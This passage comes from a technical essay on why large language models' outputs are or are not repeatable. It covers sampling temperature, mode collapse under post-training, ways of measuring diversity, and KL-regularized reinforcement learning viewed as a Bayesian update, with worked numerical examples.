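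Neither this experiment nor the Feynman test included a base model, so the claim that post-training reduces near-ties, and thereby makes each step more repeatable, is an inference from sharper distributions. To test it, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same texts to continue, change the batch size, and count how many times the top token changes per 1,000 positions.

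Numerical differences can also disrupt post-training itself. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a fast program usually generates the answers, and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the answers come from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained, so the training is no longer strictly on-policy. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with RLVR on maths problems. When it ignored the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when it either corrected for the mismatch mathematically or made the two programs' probabilities identical to the last bit. The test used one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show how common the collapse is.

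### Temperature settings that users can no longer change

Many commercial models no longer let users set the temperature to 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default. (Top_p and top_k exclude unlikely tokens before the draw.) The same rule applies to Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that requests with these settings can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

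OpenAI has similar restrictions. According to an error message that a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off.

Clear official reasons for removing the temperature setting are hard to find. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an unofficial guide for developers, reports Anthropic's statement that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. That is true, as the Feynman test shows for another model, and it means users lose less than they might think, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the setting. Users in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, speculated that OpenAI might have wanted to keep the reasoning stable. Watermarking is another conceivable motive. According to Anthropic's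 release notes for November 2026, text from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if the request changed the sampling settings, but the notes don't give this as a reason for the restriction on newer models.

### A deterministic map from text to probabilities

The word "deterministic" can now get an exact definition for the computation. Let θ be the model's weights, x the text so far, and a the arithmetic, which includes the number format and the order of every addition. Let T be the temperature and u the next number in the sequence that the seed produces. Then

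z = F(θ, a, x)

next token = S(z, T, u)

F computes the scores, and S, the sampler, turns them into probabilities and picks a token. Both functions are deterministic. If θ, a, T, the prompt and the seed are fixed, so is the entire answer, even at temperature 1. When a user gets two different answers to the same prompt from the same model at the same temperature, u or a has changed.

Post-training changes only the weights θ, so a post-trained model, like a base model, assigns one next-token distribution to each text when the arithmetic and temperature are fixed. That distribution can spread probability over many tokens, so a model that is deterministic in this sense can still give dozens of different answers when the seed varies.

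One can test a real system by repeating a prompt with the same seed while the server's load changes, and comparing the probabilities bit for bit. Thinking Machines Lab did a weaker version of this test when it obtained 1,000 identical completions, since it compared only the text, and only at temperature 0. According to vLLM's documentation, random sampling should be repeatable too. In its example, which uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, the output should be identical at any batch size.

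## How much post-training narrows the range of outputs

A post-trained model's answers to the same prompt usually resemble each other more than a base model's do. The size of the effect varies widely with the training data, the input text, and what counts as a different answer. People noticed the effect in 2022 and at first attributed it to the wrong training method.

### The discovery of mode collapse

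In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1. The model gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that the question has no one answer, while the older davinci gave varied replies. The term "mode collapse" originally described a common fault in GANs, an older type of generative network.

If training had only acted like a lower temperature, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.09%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At temperature 2, the top token falls to 30%, the sensible alternatives rise to only 3%, and the nonsensical tokens rise to 67%.

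The narrowing also persisted when janus changed the text. janus inserted an odd sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance into the middle of the reply about bugs, then let the model continue at temperature 0. The model still ended with the same closing sentence as before, word for word. janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

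On 19 November 2022, janus corrected the post, which had first attributed mode collapse to RLHF, after several credible sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had disclosed only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. That method was fine-tuning on highly rated samples, so imitating selected answers can apparently produce mode collapse without reinforcement learning.

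A reply on the same forum in March 2023 argued that RLHF does not narrow outputs more than fine-tuning does. It compared text-davinci-002 with its likely base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On a few prompts asking for random numbers, none of the three had consistently higher entropy than the others. The reply also tested a story prompt that janus had reported as repeatedly producing the same abrupt ending, in which the narrator leaves. Davinci, which hadn't had the later training, produced that ending in six of ten samples. This evidence was thin because the prompts were few and the story samples used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

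One commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure, and pointed to an anecdote in janus's post. Researchers at OpenAI had trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended up at a wedding party. The events leading up to the wedding could still vary, so next-token entropy might not have fallen.

### Measuring the spread

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over the positions in a text. Computing it requires no judgement about meaning, but it is a poor measure of how much whole answers vary. Suppose a model recommends one of eight cities, each equally likely, and the rest of its 100-token answer follows from that choice with certainty. Only one token has any entropy, which is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The average over the answer is 0.02 nats per token and the median is 0, even though the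 model can give eight quite different answers.

Now suppose another model always recommends Lisbon but chooses freely among synonyms. Its token entropy will be much higher, even though its advice is always the same.

Semantic distance is meant to catch this. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a set of sampled answers,

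semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs

The many Lisbon answers would score near 0. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so eight travel tips about eight cities may score lower than expected.

An effective number converts entropy into a count. For answers sorted into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Eight equally common answers give 8. The breakfast distribution, with 66.5% on toast, gives exp(0.83), or 2.3 breakfasts instead of 3. This method requires deciding which answers belong in the same group. The Vendi score uses a table of pairwise similarities instead. It divides the table by the number of answers, uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares, and applies the same formula. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.38 answers.

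Other measures count distinct word sequences or check whether one answer contradicts another, and one measure can change without the others changing. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from that of finished outputs and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. So the 2023 reply could have been right about token entropy on its prompts without showing that RLHF preserves the variety of whole answers.

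### A controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) published an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B by SFT to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further by RLHF, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT version. For general instruction following, they used models that another team had built from LLaMA 7B in much the same way.

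To measure diversity, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. They compared the outputs for each input with one another, then compared one output per input across inputs. RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for a single input. On some measures, it also made outputs for different inputs more alike, though much less so than in the wedding party example.

This is better evidence than the forum posts, since both models had the same origin and the researchers knew how each was made. It counts against the claim that RLHF adds no narrowing of its own. One possible reason for the narrowing, given in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), is that rewarding answers the model itself sampled tends to make its likely tokens even more likely. But the RLHF models did better than the SFT models, especially on inputs unlike those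 in training. Because Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, their result doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of output diversity from the base model onwards in 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Their 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the written-out reasoning before comparing a model's 16 answers to each prompt, so the scores cover only final answers.

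The table shows changes in semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over all tasks.

| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and then goes through SFT again on about 2.2 million examples. It had 38% of the base model's diversity before this second round and 62% after it. The second round therefore increased diversity, so SFT doesn't always narrow outputs to the same degree.

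Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. Two related models wrote the reasoning traces for Think, while the answers for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. That is plausible, since SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its reference answers, and two similar teachers produce a narrow one. But the Instruct data also lacked the reasoning traces and included additional kinds of task, and the two routes began SFT from different models. An experiment would have to vary only the number of teachers to isolate its effect.

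DPO reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left before DPO. Reinforcement learning had small effects on average but large ones in some cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning without SFT can improve a model while preserving its diversity, because models whose accuracy changed so little could be expected to keep most of their diversity. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The result also depended somewhat on the type of reward, with RL-Zero keeping 99% of the base model's diversity after training on rewards for following instructions and 88% after training on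 rewards for working code.

On a story-writing task, the post-trained model Think used a wider range of phrases than its base model but told fewer kinds of story. Lexical diversity, which reflects how many distinct word sequences appear, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Another language model, acting as judge, still chose Think's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

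Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers are alike because its reasoning keeps leading to the same conclusion. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers. Diversity hardly changed, apart from small increases on stories and on one instruction-following task. They conclude that the collapse in diversity is in the weights and that changes at inference time (when the finished model is running) can't fix it alone. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that removing this model's reasoning doesn't restore variety. It puts the model in a situation unlike its training, and it doesn't test other instructions or examples in the prompt.

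### Losing only the wrong answers

Some of the diversity lost in post-training comes from removing wrong answers. A base model that answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 54, 56 and 63 has more varied answers than a model that always gives 56. Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect on six tasks with checkable answers by computing semantic diversity over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.20 over all answers from the base model to the post-trained one, but by 0.10 over correct answers, then half of the loss persists among correct answers and the other half comes from removing mistakes.

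| Task | Loss from removing wrong answers | Loss among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 17% | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 36–43% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | over 90% | under 10% |

The low figures for code may understate the narrowing, because embeddings designed for ordinary prose can miss differences between programs. In a comparison of program structure, Think's correct solutions were more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models.

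Narrowing also changes how much repeated sampling helps. Choosing the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raises the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points over a single attempt. Think gains only 0.4 points, since it is nearly always right and its 16 answers nearly always agree. This method can lower accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, as it did for every model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

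### Sameness across different models

Asking several models instead of one adds variety only if the models tend to give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which it discusses in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

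Those similarities are hard to judge without knowing how alike good answers to one request have to be. Jiang and colleagues gave randomly paired answers as a reference, which mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they warn in the current version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer one. They took answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, about 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That share is still two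 to three times the new baseline, but much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and their answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, the river appeared in 80.5% and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 after excluding the 132 answers that offered several metaphors to choose from.

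People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit faithfully. Settling this would require human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The evidence is mixed on how much variety a prompt can recover. In tests, asking for a metaphor in the manner of a poet known for startling imagery made the answers' embeddings more diverse. Among the answers an AI labeller could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the labeller could classify fewer answers than before, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that may be due to chance. So a prompt can shift the output distribution without retraining, though perhaps more in wording than in ideas.

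These findings do not show that post-training is what makes different models' outputs similar. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from shared pretraining data, preference training, memorisation or training on text generated by other models. The Gwern.net page *Generative AI mode collapse* argues for the last explanation, saying that so many developers train on ChatGPT's output that even models without RLHF imitate it.

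### The same model, reading different texts

Asking a chatbot for 16 answers tests it in the role developers trained it for. Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct outside that role. Its median token entropy was 0.02 nats when it processed its own chat answers and 1.74 nats when the same weights processed ordinary web text without chat formatting. These entropies are equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

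The two kinds of text differ in author, format and subject, and a chatbot's prose may just be easier to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, and gave all the answers to Llama in three formats: as the assistant's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, by the most in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the answers whichever model wrote them, and format had only a modest effect.

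Llama's answers might be unusually predictable, so the researchers repeated the test with every pairing of the five models. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which predictable writing by one model can't explain.

This advantage for a model's own text grew with size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. That is far smaller than the difference between 0.02 and 1.74. The larger difference is between medians and the smaller one is between averages, so one can't simply subtract them, but most of the larger difference probably comes from the kind of text and its format rather than from who wrote it.

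When the researchers instructed all five models to speak as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama write under eight personas and read the resulting texts under each of the eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

The base version of a larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, had essentially no advantage on its own text. After SFT, the model had an advantage in the assistant's turn, but in the other two formats its entropy was higher on its own text than on other models' text. DPO extended the advantage to all three formats, and RLVR widened it somewhat. SFT and DPO were therefore enough to produce the advantage, although the model generated no fresh answers during either stage.

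### Surprise and commitment

A model could have lower entropy on its own text without anything as elaborate as recognising the author. Its own tokens are, on average, less surprising to it. The surprise of a token is its log loss, and when the model samples from its own distribution at temperature 1, the expected surprise equals the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a text with next-token entropy H, appended tokens ranging from the most likely to rather unlikely ones, and measured the entropy at the next position. If S is the appended token's surprise, a straight line fitted the results reasonably well:

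relative change in entropy ≈ a × (S − H)/H + b

The slope a was similar for the base and post-trained models. In both, a more surprising token raised the next entropy, and a less surprising one lowered it. The models differed in b, the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. It was near zero when either model read web text, but strongly negative when the post-trained model began an answer in chat format.

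To test whether surprise causes the change, the researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that track surprise. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. Pushing them along directions that track entropy itself had very little effect. The experiment shows that the surprise signal can control entropy, but it does not show how, or how much of the difference between chat and web text the signal explains.

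Some of the narrowing happens before the answer begins. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. For every request, the post-trained model chose fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common one more often. They then started the answer with a few words on one topic, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own reply to a request specifically about haggis. With this opening, the post-trained model had higher entropy over the following text after the open-ended request than after the specific one. The base model had lower entropy after the open-ended request, perhaps because the opening narrowed down the question.

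When asked, the post-trained model could also report that someone had supplied the start of its answer. Replacing its internal record of the user's question with the record of a question that matched the supplied text largely suppressed these reports. The surprise signal played no part in them, since changing it alone did not affect the reports.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as evidence for their proposed shift from simulation to enaction. A system that acts as a character, instead of predicting one, can settle on an answer and carry it out, so one would expect low entropy. They also describe a less ambitious explanation. Post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, which leads to fewer surprising tokens. The base model already responded to low surprise with more confidence, so the post-trained model's confidence rises further. That feedback would produce much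 of the same data without any shift to enaction. The early commitment to a topic fits enaction well, but a model that had learned strong favourites by imitation might also commit early.

The experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and some tested only Llama models. They don't cover agents, whose context mixes the model's own text with web pages, files and the output of other programs. The entropy of an agent's output distribution might rise and fall many times within a single task.

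Karouzos and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the weights, while Asvin G. and Lindsey find that it depends on context. They can both be right, because the weights determine a separate output distribution for each context. Post-training can make these distributions very narrow after a user's question but leave them much wider in the middle of a news article. janus had already noticed a similar pattern in text-davinci-002, where questions and instructions were very likely to trigger mode collapse, but outputs from some other prompts varied much like a base model's. Comparing a base model on plain text with a post-trained model in a chat window therefore measures the effect of changing both the format and the weights.

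## Post-training as a Bayesian update of the base model

If post-training worked like a Bayesian update, it would probably narrow a model's outputs, since evidence usually moves probability towards fewer possibilities. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has exactly the form of Bayes' rule, because it is the starting model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. It is less clear whether real post-trained models come close to that optimum, because some recipes have no KL penalty and training with one can still miss the optimum.

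### Deriving the tilted distribution

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and q any distribution over answers that training might produce. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p₀:

KL(q‖p₀) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p₀(y) )

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training with a KL penalty of weight β tries to maximise

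J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p₀)

The tilted distribution multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_β(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. To see that this distribution maximises J, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β [ ln p_β(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z ]

Now put this expression in place of r(y) in J. The terms with ln p₀ cancel, which leaves

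J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖p_β)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so only q = p_β maximizes J. DPO uses the same equation for r(y). Its loss uses β ln(p/p₀) as the reward of an answer, and ln Z cancels because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the starting model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood and the tilted distribution as the posterior. To make this a literal Bayesian update, they define an event, "this text is optimal", and set its probability for text y to exp(r(y)), which requires rewards to be 0 or lower. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the starting model's distribution given that its text is inoffensive.

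Suppose a base model tells a mild joke 60% of the time and a risky one 40% of the time, and that the mild joke has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the risky one 30%. Given that the joke is inoffensive, Bayes' rule multiplies 0.6 by 0.9 and 0.4 by 0.3, giving 0.54 and 0.12, which rescale to 82% and 18%. Reinforcement learning has exactly this optimum when the reward is the log probability that the joke is inoffensive and the KL penalty toward the base model has weight β = 1.

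A real network can't represent every possible distribution. Since J increases as KL(q‖p_β) falls, training searches for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the KL penalty keeps a model from collapsing onto the highest-scoring text, which could otherwise happen even with a perfect reward. They also note that methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to produce repetitive text. They conclude that the good results come from matching the target distribution.

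Staying close to the starting model may help for a more mundane reason, whether or not the result is a posterior. A reward model learns from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, and its scores may be unreliable for very different text. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account doesn't explain why, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found, the average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The account also offers little guidance on how to choose β.

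This Bayesian update is also unusual because the hypotheses are possible answers and the evidence is that a developer or rater would approve of the answer. If raters approve of a popular falsehood, the update makes the model more likely to state it. So a model could match this posterior exactly and still handle evidence in a prompt badly.

### From a small reward gap to near-certainty

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. The table shows the tilted distribution when the reward gap is only 0.1.

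| β | Probability of A if A scores 0.1 higher | Probability of B if B scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 42.4% |
| 0.1 | 80.3% | 64.4% |
| 0.05 | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 99.993% |

At β = 0.05, the gap multiplies the odds by exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.39. If A scores higher, its odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, a probability of about 92%.

In RLHF, a reward gap of 0.1 between responses A and B means that the reward model gives A a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison with B. Dividing the reward by β = 0.05 multiplies it by 20, so this weak evidence counts in the posterior as if 20 independent sources had supplied it. Almost any reward can be turned into a log-likelihood by subtracting a constant, which leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Meeting this formal requirement doesn't ensure that β gives the evidence a sensible weight.

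Korbak's interpretation allows for very narrow optima, because Bayes' rule can produce very narrow posteriors. GX-Chen and colleagues state an apparently opposite view in the title of their 2026 conference paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The formula gives a very narrow optimum when β is small compared with the reward gaps, as in the last row of the table. A lopsided starting model can have the same effect. If two answers earn the same reward but one is 1,000 times as likely as the other at the start, it remains 1,000 times as likely at every β.

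The formula conflicts with the claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every answer some probability. At β = 0.01, if A scores higher, B still has some probability but would appear only about once in 33,000 samples.

### Five possible answers

RLVR gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers a reward of 0, so the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a base model that has five possible answers, three of which are correct.

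| Distribution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 (wrong) | Answer 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 14.6% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 17.6% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 19.6% | 43.2% | 35.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Filtered model | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

The filtered model is the base model conditioned on its answer being correct. Dymetman proves that it is the closest distribution to the base model, in KL divergence, among distributions that produce only correct answers. The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β gets smaller. At every β, answer 2 is 2.2 times as likely as answer 1, as in the base model.

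Entropy falls from 1.57 nats in the base model to 1.05 in the filtered model, although the relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same. A drop in entropy is therefore not evidence against the Bayesian interpretation, but a change in the odds between two equally rewarded answers would be.

The same β has very different effects on easy and hard problems. A β of about 0.23 raises the success rate to 90% on a problem that the base model gets right 10% of the time, but to only 7.5% on one that it gets right once in 1,000 attempts. If the base model is right half the time, a β twice as large is enough to reach 90%.

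### When a narrow model wins

Dymetman also compares two imperfect models that training might produce. One is close to the filtered model but gives wrong answers 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but nearly always gives answer 3.

| Candidate | Probabilities of the five answers | Correct | KL from base | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.441 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
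| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 1.223 | 0.858 | 0.919 |

The concentrated model's reward is 0.05 higher and its divergence is 0.782 higher, so it scores better on reward minus β times divergence when β is below 0.05/0.782, or about 0.064. To match the filtered model, it would have to move 54% of its probability from one answer to another, compared with 7% for the varied model.

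The filtered model has a higher J than either candidate, 0.931 at β = 0.1 and 0.965 at β = 0.05, so the problem arises only if training can't produce it. That is plausible, because a language model has to choose its first token before its answer can be checked. Suppose a base model starts 80% of its proofs by induction and 20% by contradiction, and that these proofs succeed 10% and 60% of the time. The filtered model starts 40% by induction and 60% by contradiction. To match it, a network has to account for both success rates when it chooses the first token, and for similar success rates at every later step. Memorising one correct proof is much easier. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly.

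He tests the idea on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the base model generates a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it can't compare the last token with the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that each repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them, although nine sequences are correct.

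By one measure, a model of the same type can get much closer to the filtered model, with 37% of its probability misplaced, compared with about 67% for the heavily trained one. But getting closer means being right less often. When Dymetman optimised a model to cover all nine correct sequences, it was right only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. He presents collapse as a qualitative prediction and doesn't claim to have proved it for language models in general. An ordinary language model can look back at the first token, so it wouldn't have this limitation.

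### Training that doesn't match the formula

Teams that leave the KL penalty out of RLVR argue, as Dymetman notes, that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, every distribution over correct answers earns an average reward of 1, so a model that always writes the same correct proof scores as well as the filtered model. The base model then matters only as the starting point for training.

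SFT doesn't fit Korbak's formula either. The SFT objective in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't include the base model, so with enough data and training, SFT can erase the base model's preferences entirely. Most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 Think happened during SFT, so the formula doesn't describe it. When reinforcement learning follows SFT, its prior is usually the fine-tuned model, not the base model.

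Developers can also change the prior partway through. If they train to the optimum, use the resulting model as the new reference for the penalty, and train again on the same reward, the two factors multiply, which gives the same result as one round with half the β. In Bayesian terms, this is updating twice on the same evidence.

Even a recipe with a KL penalty may not optimise J. Programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an accurate estimate can still push the weights in the wrong direction on average. The effect depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the training loss. One common estimator works correctly in the reward, but in the loss its average effect on the weights is zero, so it adds noise without acting as a penalty. Standard GRPO adds a different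 estimator to the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that this doesn't optimise the intended objective, although training was stable. In their experiments on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the version with correct average updates gave better results on maths and on science questions unlike the training problems.

### How equally good answers drift apart

Even if two answers earn the same reward, training can change the odds between them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training without a KL penalty, in which small steps adjust one score for each possible outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

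rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

A more likely outcome gets a larger push because its probability multiplies its advantage. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first two are correct. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. Following the equation until 1% of answers are wrong brings the two correct answers to about 78% and 21%. A tilted distribution with the same error rate would have them at 62% and 37%.

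Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the optimisation algorithm. Huang and colleagues consider an ideal training step that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. This step multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so 50% and 30% keep their ratio. The drift in the example therefore depends on how the algorithm takes its steps. A KL penalty also makes a difference, because with one, the kind of training that Sinha and colleagues analyse would converge to the tilted distribution. Their result is still a problem for training without the penalty, and it shows that a weak penalty has to counteract a tendency to collapse.

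One modification of GRPO divides each reward by the share of sampled answers that reach the same outcome. If 12 of 16 answers reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 4. In a test on a grid with four equally good targets, ordinary GRPO put most of the probability on one target, while the modified version covered all four. But the modified version is designed to make probabilities proportional to reward, so two equally good outcomes end up equally likely even if the base model strongly favoured one of them. It preserves variety by discarding the prior, so it doesn't perform a Bayesian update either.

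Real training steps also depend on random samples. Huang and colleagues show that this noise can reduce variety over time even when training doesn't favor any answer. As an extreme case, suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. It draws 16 samples, sets its probabilities to their exact proportions, and repeats. The chance that two samples differ starts at 50% and shrinks by a sixteenth per round on average, to about 2% after 50 rounds. Once an answer disappears from the samples, it can't come back. Ordinary training changes the weights much less in each round, so variety shrinks far more slowly.

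Huang and colleagues counter the drift by applying the KL penalty only to the distribution among correct answers, so the model can become more accurate without being penalized. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, this method preserved the variety of correct answers while allowing higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. It didn't prevent every change, because all the answers depend on the same weights.

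### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated sampling can test how close a trained model is to the filtered model. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The tilted distribution has a higher success rate than the base model at every β on any problem the base model sometimes solves, so its pass@k should never be lower.

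According to Dymetman, studies such as Yue et al. (2025) have found the reverse. RLVR improves pass@1, but at large k the trained model's pass@k sometimes falls below the base model's. A made-up example with two test problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 96% |
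| Trained, collapsed | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 99.6% | 60% | 79.8% | 100% |

The exact optimum would raise the success rate on the hard problem from 1% to 60%. Real training can easily miss this gain. With 16 samples per problem, all 16 attempts at the hard problem fail 85% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from it. Updates from easier problems also change the same weights and may remove the rare solution.

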